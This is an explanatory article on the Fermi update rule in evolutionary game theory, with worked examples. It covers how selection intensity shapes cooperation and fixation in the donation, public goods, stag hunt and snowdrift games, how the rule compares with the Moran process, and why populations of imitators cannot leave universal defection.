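# The Fermi update rule: imitation, selection intensity and the all-defector trap

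## What is the Fermi update rule?

The Fermi update rule is a formula for the probability that one player in a game copies another player's strategy. The probability rises as the other player's payoff increases relative to the first player's own. Biologists, physicists and economists use the rule in simulations and mathematical models of how behaviour spreads through a population. Much of that work is about whether cooperation can survive among players who each earn more by not helping others.

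The rule belongs to evolutionary game theory, a field that goes back to John Maynard Smith and George Price in the 1970s. Classical game theory studies what rational players would choose, while evolutionary game theory studies populations in which each member simply has a strategy and strategies that earn more become more common. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, describe two interpretations of this process. In the genetic one, organisms inherit their strategies and payoff stands for reproductive success. In the cultural one, players imitate whoever is doing well, which requires much less reasoning than working out the best move. The Fermi update rule fits both interpretations, though its vocabulary comes mostly from the cultural one.

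### The games

The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns the reward R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns the temptation T and the cooperator gets the "sucker's payoff" S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, use the values 5, 3, 1 and 0 and retell the story behind the name. The police separate two suspects and offer each a much shorter sentence for incriminating the other. Confessing (defecting) is the better choice whatever the other suspect does, so both confess, and both do worse than if they had kept quiet.

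Much of the mathematics is simpler in a special case, the donation game. A cooperator gives up c to provide the other player with a benefit b, where b is greater than c, and a defector does neither. With b = 2 and c = 1, two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator earns −1 and the defector earns 2. A player earns exactly c more by defecting than by cooperating against any opponent, which makes the payoff gap between the two strategies easy to track.

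Physicists who place players on a lattice (a grid on which each player meets only its neighbours) tend to use the weak prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation pays 1, defecting on a cooperator pays b > 1, and everything else pays 0, so b is the only adjustable number. The game is "weak" because a cooperator facing a defector gets the same payoff as a defector facing a defector (S = P), whereas in the standard game the cooperator gets less (S < P). Here b is the temptation to defect, not the benefit in the donation game.

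The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. Each member of a group of size G can contribute 1 to a pot, which is multiplied by r and shared equally among all G members. In a group of five with r = 3, a player gets back only 0.6 of each unit she contributes, so she does better by keeping it. Yet each player gains 2 if all five contribute, and nothing if nobody does. Within a group, a free-rider always finishes exactly 1 ahead of a contributor, because both receive the same share. Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) therefore conclude in *The Cooperation Ceiling* that when the whole population plays as one group, a copying rule based only on payoff differences does not respond to r at all.

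### One step of the rule

Every player has a strategy, everyone plays, and everyone has a payoff. Then:

1. Pick one player at random. This is the focal player, the one who may change strategy.
2. Pick another player at random. This is the model player. In a well-mixed population, where everyone is equally likely to meet and copy everyone else, the model can be anybody. In a structured population (a lattice or a network) it has to be one of the focal player's neighbours.
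3. Subtract the focal player's payoff from the model's payoff.
4. The focal player copies the model's strategy with the probability below, and otherwise keeps its own.

probability of copying = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (model's payoff − focal player's payoff)))

The model player keeps its strategy, and if the two already play the same way, nothing changes. Payoffs then adjust to the new mix of strategies, and the process repeats with a new pair. Some modellers instead let the whole population revise at once, as in *Long-range social pressure and the evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks* (2026). On a lattice, simultaneous and one-at-a-time revision produce fundamentally different patterns, according to Szabó and Fáth's review *Evolutionary games on graphs*.

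The parameter β, called the selection intensity, is zero or larger and sets how strongly a payoff difference affects the chance that one player copies another.

| β | Worse-paid player copies better-paid | Better-paid player copies worse-paid | Odds of copying upward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 1.11 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 2.72 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | about 22,000 to 1 |

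The last column follows from the odds of copying. If x is β times the payoff gap, the chance of copying is 1/(1 + exp(−x)) and the chance of not copying is exp(−x)/(1 + exp(−x)). Dividing the first by the second gives odds of exp(x), so each increase of 1/β in the payoff gap multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72. The odds never reach zero at any finite β, so a player will sometimes copy someone who earns less. When x is small, the chance of copying is close to the straight line 1/2 + x/4, which gives 0.525 again for β = 0.1 and a gap of 1.

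Suppose a well-mixed population of 100 players, 50 of them cooperators, all play the donation game against one another with b = 2 and c = 1, and each player's payoff is its average over 99 opponents. A cooperator meets 49 other cooperators and earns 49 × 2/99 − 1, or −0.01. A defector meets 50 cooperators and earns 50 × 2/99, or 1.01. The gap is 1.02 regardless of the number of cooperators, and it exceeds 1 because a cooperator cannot receive its own donation. At β = 1, a cooperator who looks at a defector switches with probability 0.735, and a defector who looks at a cooperator switches with probability 0.265. In one update step, the draw picks a cooperator as focal player and a defector as model about a quarter of the time, and the reverse equally often. The number of cooperators therefore falls by one with probability 0.19, rises by one with probability 0.07, and stays the same in the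 remaining three quarters of steps.

*Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2006) sums payoffs over all opponents instead of averaging them. In the same population, this turns a payoff gap of 1.02 into 101, so at β = 1 the better-paid player is almost certain to be copied. A β of about 0.01 with summed payoffs has the same effect as β = 1 with averaged payoffs.

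This is one instance of a general property that *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) sets out: multiplying every payoff by a factor λ has the same effect as multiplying β by λ, while adding a constant to every payoff has no effect. A value of β therefore means little without the payoffs. The prisoner's dilemma in the 2006 paper, with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1, is equivalent to the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, since it is the same game with 2 added to every payoff. The evolutionary baseline in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) relies on the scaling property, so raising the stakes of the game there has the same effect as raising β.

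### What repetition leads to

If players only copy one another, a finite population eventually ends up with everyone playing the same strategy. With two strategies, that means all cooperators or all defectors. Both are absorbing states, which the process can enter but never leave, because nobody can copy a strategy that no one uses. The probability of each outcome depends on β and the starting mix. Modellers usually study the hardest start for a new strategy, when only one player uses it. The fixation probability is the chance that the whole population ends up adopting that strategy. At β = 0, payoffs have no influence and strategies spread or vanish by chance alone, which population geneticists call neutral drift.

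Many models add exploration, which biologists call mutation. With a small probability μ, the focal player adopts a random strategy instead of copying anyone. In *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, for instance, an exploring player replaces its strategy with one drawn from a large set of rules for repeated play. Exploration lets lost strategies return, so uniform populations are no longer absorbing.

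### The name, and two notations that run opposite ways

The name comes from physics. In the quantum statistics that Enrico Fermi and Paul Dirac worked out independently in 1926, the same S-shaped curve gives the probability that an electron occupies a state of a given energy. States well below a reference energy, the Fermi level, are almost surely full, states well above it are almost surely empty, and a state exactly at that level has a one-half chance of being full. Temperature sets how sharply the probability changes around the Fermi level. The update rule uses only this curve, with the payoff gap in place of the energy difference. Economists know the curve as the logit function.

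Physicists write the rule with a noise parameter K, by analogy with temperature, and divide the payoff gap by K where others multiply it by β. So K = 1/β, and the K = 0.1 in *Long-range social pressure and the evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks* is equivalent to β = 10. Payoffs hardly affect imitation when K is high and almost entirely determine it when K is low. Traulsen and Hauert write w instead of β, and *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding* uses s.

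Some papers mislabel the noise parameter K. *Reputation-driven Cooperation in Lattice-based Decentralized Federated Learning through Evolutionary Game Theory* (Huynh, Tran and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to devices that train a machine-learning model together without a central server. It calls K the "selection intensity" but correctly states that copying becomes a coin toss as K grows without limit, which means that selection weakens as K increases. *Involution game with migration and spatial heterogeneity of social resources* (2026) uses both labels for k, "selection intensity (noise level)". The parameter is a selection intensity if it multiplies the payoff gap in the formula and noise if it divides the gap.

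### Where the rule came from

The function entered game theory through a model without imitation, in the economist Lawrence Blume's *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction* (1993). Players on a lattice play against their neighbours. At random moments, a player reconsiders her action and compares what each of her options would earn against her neighbours' current play. The log odds that she picks one action over another are proportional to the difference in their payoffs, as Blume later summarised in *How Noise Matters* (1994). She never compares her payoff with anyone else's, and she can choose an action that none of her neighbours uses, which an imitator cannot do.

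Blume's version is closer to the physics. In 1963 Roy Glauber proposed a rule for how the Ising model, a lattice of tiny magnets that point up or down, changes over time. Each magnet flips with a probability given by the same curve, applied to the change in energy that its flip would cause. Szabó and Fáth show that Blume's rule is equivalent to Glauber's for games in which changes in a single function, much like an energy, match each player's gain from switching strategies.

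The copying version appeared in 1998, when the physicists György Szabó and Csaba Tőke modified a well-known model by Martin Nowak and Robert May in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*. In Nowak and May's model, each player deterministically copies the strategy of the highest scorer among itself and its neighbours. Szabó and Tőke instead had a randomly chosen player pick one random neighbour and copy its strategy with the Fermi probability. They included the noise K "to permit irrational choices". They also chose the rule because it suited the approximation method they wanted to use to analyse the model, a reason that later users seldom repeat. They offered no evidence that people or animals copy this way, and didn't need any to study how cooperation dies out on a lattice.

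In 2006, Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco extended the rule from lattices to finite, well-mixed populations as a general model called "pairwise comparison". The main alternative was the Moran process from population genetics, in which one player reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness and its offspring replaces a random member of the population. Fitness in that process is usually 1 − w + w × payoff, where w is the selection intensity. Fitness must stay positive, which limits w. For example, a lone cooperator among defectors in the donation game with c = 1 has a payoff of −1, so w must be below one half. The Fermi update rule has no such limit, because it works with any payoff gap, positive or negative, at any β. Traulsen and colleagues could therefore use one parameter to cover the whole range from neutral drift to always copying the player with the higher payoff, and they derived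 a formula for the fixation probability that holds throughout that range. At low β, their process behaves like the Moran process under weak selection.

Other copying rules remained in use. Under "imitate if better", the focal player always switches if the model earned more and never otherwise. Under proportional imitation, the chance of switching grows in proportion to the gap, and a player never copies someone who earned less. The Fermi update rule differs from both because it allows a player to copy someone who earned less. These mistakes mostly cancel out in a very large population, but Traulsen and colleagues stress that they can decide which strategy takes over in a small one.

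## How does selection intensity change the outcome in a well-mixed population?

In a very large population, selection intensity mostly changes how fast defectors displace cooperators. In a small one, it also changes which strategy is likely to take over. Both results follow from the odds of a single update step.

### The odds of one step

Let j be the number of cooperators among N players, and let π_C and π_D be the payoffs of a cooperator and a defector at that moment. The number of cooperators rises by one if the draw picks a defector as focal player and a cooperator as model, and the defector copies. It falls by one if the roles are reversed and the cooperator copies. Traulsen and Hauert write the two probabilities as

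T⁺ = (j/N) × ((N − j)/N) × 1/(1 + exp(−β(π_C − π_D)))

T⁻ = (j/N) × ((N − j)/N) × 1/(1 + exp(+β(π_C − π_D)))

The factors in front are the chance of drawing such a pair. They are identical in both lines, so they cancel when we divide the chance of losing a cooperator by the chance of gaining one. What remains simplifies to

T⁻/T⁺ = exp(−β(π_C − π_D))

In the running example (N = 100, b = 2, c = 1), the payoff gap π_C − π_D is −1.02 whatever the number of cooperators, so at every step the population is exp(1.02β) times as likely to lose a cooperator as to gain one. This ratio is 2.77 at β = 1, 1.11 at β = 0.1, and only 1.01 at β = 0.01.

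### A very large population

Measure time so that each player gets one chance to revise per unit of time, on average. The share of cooperators, x, then changes at the rate T⁺ − T⁻, and subtracting the two probabilities gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x) × tanh(β(π_C − π_D)/2)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and equals 0 at 0. Traulsen and colleagues add a random term of size √(x(1 − x)/N) to this equation to account for chance. When half the players cooperate, chance typically moves the share of cooperators by 5 percentage points per unit of time if N = 100, and by half a percentage point if N = 10,000. The random term disappears in an infinite population.

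When y is close to zero, tanh(y) is nearly equal to y, so for small β the equation becomes dx/dt = (β/2) × x(1 − x)(π_C − π_D). This is the replicator equation multiplied by β/2, which only changes how fast the population evolves. The replicator equation is the standard model of evolution in infinite populations, in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average.

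At larger β the two equations differ because tanh never exceeds 1, which limits how fast copying can change the population. In the donation game with c = 1 and an infinite population, the payoff gap is exactly −1, and the cooperators' share falls from 50% to 1% in about 919 units of time at β = 0.01, 92 at β = 0.1 and 10 at β = 1. No β brings this time below 4.6, whereas the replicator equation with time scaled by β/2 would give 0.9 at β = 10. The direction of change is the same in both equations, since tanh always has the sign of its argument. With two strategies, an infinite population therefore reaches the same final state from a given starting mix at every positive β.

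*Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) shows that, of the update rules it compares, only the Fermi rule fails to reproduce the standard replicator equation in an infinite population, except under weak selection. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, attributes this to the curvature of the Fermi function. If the chance of copying is proportional to the payoff gap, the replicator equation follows exactly, even when each player's payoff comes from a single game against one random opponent. This result does not hold for a curved function such as Fermi's, because averaging the function over random payoff gaps gives a different value from applying it to the average gap.

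Suppose half the population in a donation game cooperates, β = 1, and every player has played once. A cooperator who met a cooperator earned 1, and a defector who met a defector earned 0, so the cooperator in a mixed pair has the higher payoff a quarter of the time. Averaging over all the pairings gives −0.34, compared with tanh(−0.5) = −0.46 for expected payoffs, so cooperation declines about a quarter more slowly. Traulsen, Pacheco and Nowak (2007) point out in *Pairwise comparison and selection temperature in evolutionary game dynamics* that chance variation in payoffs generally acts like a lower β.

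### A small population

In a finite population, luck can carry a worse-paid strategy all the way. To find how often, let φ_j be the chance that a population with j cooperators ends up all cooperators. Then φ_0 = 0 and φ_N = 1, since nobody can copy an absent strategy. In between, the next step leads to j − 1, to j + 1 or nowhere:

φ_j = T⁻ φ_{j−1} + T⁺ φ_{j+1} + (1 − T⁻ − T⁺) φ_j

Rearranging gives

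φ_{j+1} − φ_j = (T⁻/T⁺) × (φ_j − φ_{j−1})

Each difference is the extra chance of success that one more cooperator brings. The equation ties every such gain to the previous one through the step ratio. The first gain is φ_1 itself, the fixation probability of a lone cooperator, which we can call ρ_C. The second gain is ρ_C times the ratio at j = 1, the third is that times the ratio at j = 2, and so on. All N gains must add up to 1, because they lead from φ_0 = 0 to φ_N = 1. Solving for ρ_C and inserting the Fermi ratio gives

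ρ_C = 1 / (1 + Σ_{k=1}^{N−1} exp(−β Σ_{j=1}^{k} (π_C(j) − π_D(j))))

The formula holds for any two-strategy game at any β. The inner sum adds up the payoff gaps between cooperators and defectors as the number of cooperators rises from one to k. If cooperators earn less than defectors over much of that range, the exponential is large and ρ_C is small.

For the donation game the gap is always −s, where s = c + b/(N − 1). The outer sum is then a geometric series, and the formula reduces to

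ρ_C = (e^{βs} − 1) / (e^{Nβs} − 1)

This shortcut works only when the payoff gap is constant. According to *Cost optimisation of individual-based institutional reward incentives for promoting cooperation* (2024), the gap is constant in the donation game and the public goods game, but not in the general prisoner's dilemma. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, for instance, defecting earns 2 more than cooperating against a cooperator but only 1 more against a defector, so the gap depends on the mix of cooperators and defectors, and we have to use the full sum.

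In the running example, s is 1.02. The same method gives the chance that a lone defector's strategy spreads to all 99 cooperators, and the chance that a population split 50–50 ends in full cooperation.

| β | Lone cooperator takes over | Lone defector takes over | 50 cooperators take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.0058 | 0.016 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.097 | 0.006 |
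| 1 | 9 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 0.64 | 7 × 10⁻²³ |

At β = 0, each of the 100 players' strategies is equally likely to take over the population, so each has a probability of 0.01. At β = 0.01, a lone cooperator still has more than half that chance. By β = 0.1 it has almost none, even though cooperators are only 1.11 times as likely to lose a player as to gain one at each step. To take over, a lone cooperator needs 99 more gains than losses, and 1.11 multiplied by itself that many times is in the tens of thousands. Dividing the third column by the second gives exactly exp(101β).

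Whether selection is weak or strong therefore depends on population size. Traulsen and Hauert put the dividing line at Nβ around 1. Strategies drift almost at random when Nβ is far below 1, while far above 1 the infinite-population result returns and a rare strategy with a lower payoff has almost no chance of taking over. With N = 100 and payoff differences of about 1, β = 0.01 puts Nβ at the dividing line. In a population of 10,000 playing the same game with the same β, a lone cooperator's chance of taking over is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶.

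### What selection intensity multiplies

The fixation formula makes two invariances from the previous section clearer, because payoffs enter it only as differences multiplied by β.

The Fermi rule depends on the difference between two players' payoffs, so anything both players receive cancels out. Foster and colleagues state this generally. If one strategy's payoff always equals the other's plus a fixed term, that term is the only feature of the game that affects the Fermi process.

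In the public goods game, the payoff gap between contributors and defectors is independent of the multiplier r only if the whole population plays as one group. Suppose instead that groups of five form at random from a population of 100, with r = 3. The two players being compared are usually in different groups, so a contributor's contribution raises her group's pot but not the other player's. A contributor's average payoff minus a defector's is now (r/5) × (95/99) − 1, or −0.42, and this gap shrinks as r grows. At β = 0.1, a lone contributor takes over with probability 6 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 5 × 10⁻⁶ when all 100 share one pot.

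The process also stays the same when every payoff is multiplied by a positive number and β is divided by it, so β = 0.01 with b = 20 and c = 10 is equivalent to β = 0.1 with b = 2 and c = 1. If β stays at 0.01, raising the stakes tenfold from b = 2 and c = 1 therefore cuts a lone cooperator's chance of taking over the population from 0.0058 to 4 × 10⁻⁶. As *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* explains, multiplying every payoff by a positive number changes no preference or equilibrium in classical game theory, and in the replicator equation it only changes the speed along the same path. For this reason many modellers choose a convenient payoff scale and then ignore it, which is safe in an infinite population but safe in a finite one only if they adjust β to match.

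### Games in which cooperation can pay

In the donation game, a higher selection intensity β only hurts cooperators. The effect differs in other games because the sign of the payoff gap between cooperators and defectors depends on the number of cooperators.

In a coordination game such as the stag hunt, where R > T > P > S, the better reply to either strategy is to match it, so each strategy earns more than the other when it is common enough. With R = 5, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0 in a population of 100, cooperators earn less than defectors when there are fewer than 26 of them and more when there are more than 26. A lone cooperator faces about the same disadvantage as in the donation game, but selection starts to favor cooperators once they make up more than about a quarter of the population.

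The fixation formula gives a lone cooperator in this game a chance of 0.0111 at β = 0.01, slightly better than the neutral 0.01. The chance drops to 0.0072 at β = 0.1 and to 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ at β = 1. The result at β = 0.01 is an instance of the one-third rule, which Traulsen and Hauert derive for large populations. Under weak selection, a single newcomer in a coordination game beats neutral chance if the tipping point lies at less than one third of the population, because newcomers meet their own type about a third of the time on average during an invasion. At higher β, this average matters less than the hardest part of the invasion, when cooperators must increase to 26 against selection.

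A lone defector among cooperators is far less likely to take over than a lone cooperator among defectors. At β = 1 its chance is about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁹, because defectors earn less than cooperators until they make up nearly three quarters of the population. Strong selection makes both uniform states very hard to leave, though full defection is still the easier of the two.

In a coexistence game, each strategy does better than the other when it is rare. In the snowdrift game, for example, two drivers are blocked by a snowdrift that either can clear at a cost c, which they split if both dig. Both get the benefit b of an open road if at least one digs. A driver does better to stay in the car if the other digs, but to dig if the other doesn't. Selection therefore pushes the population towards a mixture of the two strategies. An infinite population stays at that mixture, but a finite population without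 exploration eventually loses one of the strategies by chance.

β affects both the winner and the wait. In their 2006 paper, Traulsen and colleagues studied a snowdrift game among 20 players in which the payoffs balance at nine cooperators. At β = 0.05, cooperators took over with a probability of about 15%, and this was roughly the same for any starting share between a quarter and three quarters. At β = 0.1 it was about 2%. The starting point hardly matters because the population first moves to the mixture and then hovers around it until a long run of luck carries it to one end. Since the balance lies nearer to full defection, defection is the likelier end, and increasingly so as β rises.

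The 2007 paper by Traulsen and colleagues uses a snowdrift game with b = 1 and c = 0.5, in which the two strategies balance at about 12 cooperators in a population of 20. Strong selection makes it practically certain that cooperators eventually take over, but at β = 1 this takes about 10⁹ steps, so a probability close to 1 is a poor guide to what anyone would observe. (The paper sums payoffs over all 19 opponents, so its β = 1 corresponds to β = 19 with averaged payoffs.) The wait grows exponentially with β because cooperators earn less than defectors at every step from the mixture to full cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, a higher β shortens the wait because defectors' progress has fewer reversals.

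Average times can also be misleading. Traulsen and colleagues simulated how long a single defector takes to replace a population of 19 cooperators, counting only the runs in which it succeeds. In the prisoner's dilemma, most runs took close to the average time. Under neutral drift, a few very long runs pulled the average well above the most common value. In the snowdrift game, the times were spread so widely and evenly that they judged the average to have no predictive meaning. These simulations used only 20 players and a modest β, so the problem can arise without extreme settings.

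If players copy only those with higher payoffs, a finite population can get stuck with both strategies present. Galla (2010), in *Imitation, internal absorption and the reversal of local drift*, studied such a rule in the hawk-dove game, which has the same structure as snowdrift. If the population reaches the exact mix at which both strategies have the same payoff, nobody has a more successful player to copy, and the mix never changes unless the modeller adds copying between equals. The Fermi rule avoids this because two players with equal payoffs copy one another with probability one half at any β.

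### How far weak-selection results carry

Many formulas hold only for small β, where exponentials can be replaced by linear approximations. In the running example, the linear approximation of ρ_C is 0.01 × (1 − 50.5β). At β = 0.001 it agrees with the exact value to three digits. At β = 0.01 it gives 0.0050 instead of 0.0058, and at β = 0.02 it gives a negative probability.

An advantage of the weak-selection approximation, where it holds, is that its results depend little on exactly how players copy one another. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) replaces the Fermi function with an arbitrary copying function. To first order in β, only this function's value and slope at equal payoffs matter, and they just rescale β.

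In *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games*, Wu, García and colleagues (2013) examined whether conclusions drawn under weak selection, such as "cooperation is more common than defection", still hold when β rises. They added exploration so rare that the population is nearly always uniform, and ranked strategies by the share of time the population spends with each.

For two strategies in pairwise games the ranking never changes with β, whatever copying function one uses. For two strategies in games of three or more players it can change, and here the Fermi function turns out to be special. The ranking depends on how the two fixation probabilities compare, and under the Fermi rule

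ρ_D/ρ_C = exp(−β Σ_{j=1}^{N−1} (π_C(j) − π_D(j)))

Since β multiplies a sum that does not depend on β, raising it can move the ratio further from 1 but never across 1. Wu and colleagues tried a rescaled error function, whose S-shaped graph looks almost the same, and found a three-player game in which the ranking flipped.

With three or more strategies, the ranking of strategies under the Fermi rule can change with β. The time the population spends in each uniform state depends on the fixation probabilities between all pairs of strategies, and β changes these at different rates. In one example, groups of five play a public goods game with cooperators, defectors and punishers, who contribute and also pay to fine defectors. Punishers are the most common type under weak selection, but defectors overtake them at moderate β.

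To estimate how often the ranking of strategies depends on β, Wu and colleagues drew two million random payoff tables for each number of strategies and applied the Fermi rule in a population of 30. As β varied, the ranking changed at least once in more than a quarter of games with three strategies, over half with four, and nearly all with eight. Checking only the two ends of the range can miss these changes. Wu and colleagues prove that in some three-strategy games all strategies are equally common at β = 0 and again as β goes to infinity, but their ranking changes in between. Researchers don't choose their games at random, so these frequencies are weak evidence about any particular published model. Still, anyone comparing several strategies has to run the model at more than one β.

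*Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (2025) presents a four-strategy model of cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and not binding. In the model, cheap talk sustains cooperation in a well-mixed finite population only when selection is weak.

### How the Fermi rule compares with the Moran process

In the Moran process, players reproduce in proportion to their fitness, 1 − w + w × payoff. The chance of losing a cooperator divided by the chance of gaining one is therefore a defector's fitness divided by a cooperator's, which is close to 1 − w(π_C − π_D) for small w. For small β, the Fermi ratio is close to the same expression with β in place of w, so the two processes agree under weak selection.

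The agreement does not last. These are the chances of a lone cooperator in the running example, computed from the same fixation formula with each process's own step ratio:

| w or β | Fermi rule | Moran process |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0058 | 0.0058 |
| 0.1 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.4 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 3 × 10⁻²⁶ |

At a selection intensity of 0.4, a lone cooperator has almost no chance of taking over under either process, but the two probabilities differ by a factor of more than ten million. The Moran process depends on the ratio of fitnesses, and the same payoff gap gives a larger ratio when everyone's payoff is low. At w = 0.4, a lone cooperator has a fitness of 0.2 and the defectors around it 0.61, three times as much. A lone defector has only 1.4 times the fitness of the cooperators around it, because their payoffs are high too. Under the Fermi rule, the ratio is 1.5 in both situations.

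The multiplier r has no effect under the Fermi rule when everyone shares one pot, but Foster and colleagues find that cooperation rises with r in the Moran process. A larger pot raises everyone's fitness equally, which makes the free-rider's fixed advantage proportionally smaller. Roca and colleagues note more generally that adding a constant to all payoffs changes the dynamics under the Moran rule.

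Wu, Bauer and colleagues (2014), in *When do microscopic assumptions determine the outcome in evolutionary game dynamics?*, asked when a fitness-based process with fitness function f and a copying process with copying function g give identical fixation probabilities in every game and at every selection intensity. Two processes that agree in all games must agree in games with constant payoffs, where the fixation probability depends only on the step ratio. So f(x)/f(y) must equal g(x − y)/g(y − x) for any payoffs x and y, each already multiplied by the selection intensity. The right-hand side depends only on x − y, and the exponential is the only smooth, increasing fitness function whose ratios depend only on differences. If the probabilities of copying upward and downward across the same gap must also add up to 1, as they do under the Fermi rule, then g must be the Fermi function.

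The Fermi rule thus corresponds to exactly one Moran process, in which fitness is exp(β × payoff). The common Moran process with linear fitness doesn't correspond to any imitation rule that depends only on the payoff difference. It does correspond to a rule that depends on the two payoffs separately, in which a player copies the model with a probability equal to the model's fitness divided by the sum of both players' fitnesses.

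The two matched processes have the same fixation probabilities, but Wu and colleagues show that the expected change in the number of cooperators per step cannot be the same in both for all games. A modeller who swaps one for the other may therefore find that the population changes at a different speed.

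## Why can a population of imitators never leave universal defection by itself?

Imitation can spread a strategy that somebody already uses, but it cannot introduce one that nobody uses. In a population of defectors there is no cooperator to copy, so nobody starts cooperating. The argument has three steps:

1. A player who revises either keeps its own strategy or takes the model player's.
2. When everyone defects, both of these are defection.
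3. The focal player therefore still defects after the update, and the next update starts from the same state.

The formula for T⁺, the probability of gaining a cooperator, multiplies the Fermi function by j/N, which is zero when there are no cooperators. T⁺ is then zero whatever the payoffs or β. The model in *Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations* (2009) has absorbing states for the same reason.

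Lowering β does not help the population leave universal defection. At a low β, players often copy strategies that earn less, but β affects only whether a player copies, and here defection is the only strategy to copy. When all 100 players in the running example defect, each earns 0, so the payoff gap is 0 and a focal player copies with probability one half at any β. About half of all updates therefore replace defection with defection. Only a copying error that produced cooperation would change the population, and such an error amounts to exploration.

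### Why mixed populations end up there too

A finite population of imitators always ends up with a single strategy at any finite β, and the running example at β = 1 shows why. While both strategies are present, each step has a probability of at least 0.007 (1% × 99% × 0.735) of removing a cooperator. Ninety-nine such removals in a row are enough to eliminate the cooperators from any starting mix. Such a run is extremely unlikely, but its probability is above zero and the process continues indefinitely, so the probability of never reaching a uniform state is zero.

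This proof does not show how long the process takes. From an even split, the running example takes about 1,000 steps on average, or ten chances to revise per player, and almost always ends in full defection. Traulsen and Hauert note that in coexistence games such as snowdrift, the average time grows exponentially with population size.

*On the Imitation Strategy for Games on Graphs* (Cooper, Dyer and Mohanaraj, 2011) proves a similar contrast for proportional imitation when all players revise at once. A well-mixed population quickly settles on one strategy in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In snowdrift, it quickly reaches a mixture and stays near it for a time exponential in the number of players, and in exceptional cases it never leaves. On a ring, where each player has only two neighbours, even snowdrift players quickly settle on one strategy. The Fermi rule at finite β has no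 such exceptional cases, because every mixed state has some chance of moving in either direction. At infinite β, however, selection always pushes a snowdrift population back towards the mixture, so it could stay there forever.

### Full cooperation, other rules and rewards

Full cooperation is just as permanent as full defection. If all 100 players in the running example cooperate, each earns 1. A defector would earn 2, but no one switches because there is no defector to copy. The two states differ in how well they resist a newcomer playing the other strategy. At β = 1, a lone defector would probably take over a population of cooperators, while a lone cooperator would have practically no chance among defectors.

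Every rule that consists only of copying has these two absorbing states. Traulsen and Hauert call such rules non-innovative, meaning that a strategy that has died out never reappears. They include "imitate if better", proportional imitation, and the Moran process without mutation, in which the offspring of defectors defect. The same is true on a lattice. Szabó and Tőke pointed out in 1998 that both uniform states of their lattice persist because the rule cannot create a strategy.

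The replicator equation is also non-innovative, but it describes an infinite population, in which the share of cooperators keeps shrinking without ever reaching zero. If the payoffs later change in their favour, cooperators can recover. A finite population can lose its last cooperator, and after that imitation cannot bring cooperation back, even if the payoffs change.

Suppose an outside body pays each cooperator in the running example a bonus of 5, far more than the cost of 1. If everyone defects, nobody receives the bonus, all players still earn 0, and the population keeps defecting. If there is a single cooperator, she earns 4 and the defectors about 0.02 each, so at β = 1 her strategy takes over with probability 0.98. Fining defectors also fails when everyone defects, because they all pay the same fine and the payoff gaps stay at zero.

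A model of incentives therefore needs some way to introduce strategies that the population lacks. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) uses the Fermi rule and notes that uniform populations are absorbing without mutation or exploration. It then works with rare mutants and their fixation probabilities.

### Missing information

Imitators stay in universal defection even when cooperating would earn a higher payoff. The trap therefore doesn't depend on the incentives of the prisoner's dilemma, in which a lone cooperator does worse than the defectors around it.

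In a public goods game with a single group of five players and r = 6, each unit a player contributes returns 1.2 to her, so she gains by contributing whatever the others do. If nobody contributes, all five earn 0. The first to contribute one unit would earn 0.2, and if all five did, each would earn 5. Yet five imitators who start by keeping their money will keep it forever. An imitator knows only its own payoff and the strategy and payoff of the player it might copy, which here are 0, "keep" and 0. It would see the same with r = 2, when contributing loses money, because none of this information depends on what contributing would have earned.

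If someone does contribute, she earns 0.2 and each of the other four earns 1.2, so she is likely to copy a free-rider even though switching back lowers her payoff. At β = 1, contributing spreads to the whole group with probability 0.012, compared with 0.2 by chance alone.

That second problem depends on everyone sharing one pot. If 100 players instead form random groups of five, again with r = 6, a lone contributor still earns 0.2, but the free-riders earn only 0.05 on average because they are rarely in her group. At β = 1 her strategy now takes over with probability 0.14, fourteen times the neutral chance. Imitation therefore favours contributing as soon as one player does it, but a population made up entirely of free-riders never changes because it has no contributor to imitate.

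Blume's rule supplies that, because its players compare their own options instead of other people's payoffs. In the group of five with r = 6 and no contributors, a player who revises compares the 0 she earns with the 0.2 she would get by contributing, and contributes with probability 0.55 at β = 1, or 0.88 at β = 10. Unlike an imitator, she needs to know the payoff of an untried action.

A player following Blume's rule sometimes makes mistakes, so she will leave full defection even when cooperating lowers her payoff. In the running example, switching to cooperation lowers her payoff by exactly 1 whatever the others do, so she chooses it with probability 0.27 at β = 1. In the long run, about 27 of the 100 players cooperate on average. At β = 10 that average falls to 0.005 players. The population still leaves full defection, but it returns almost at once.

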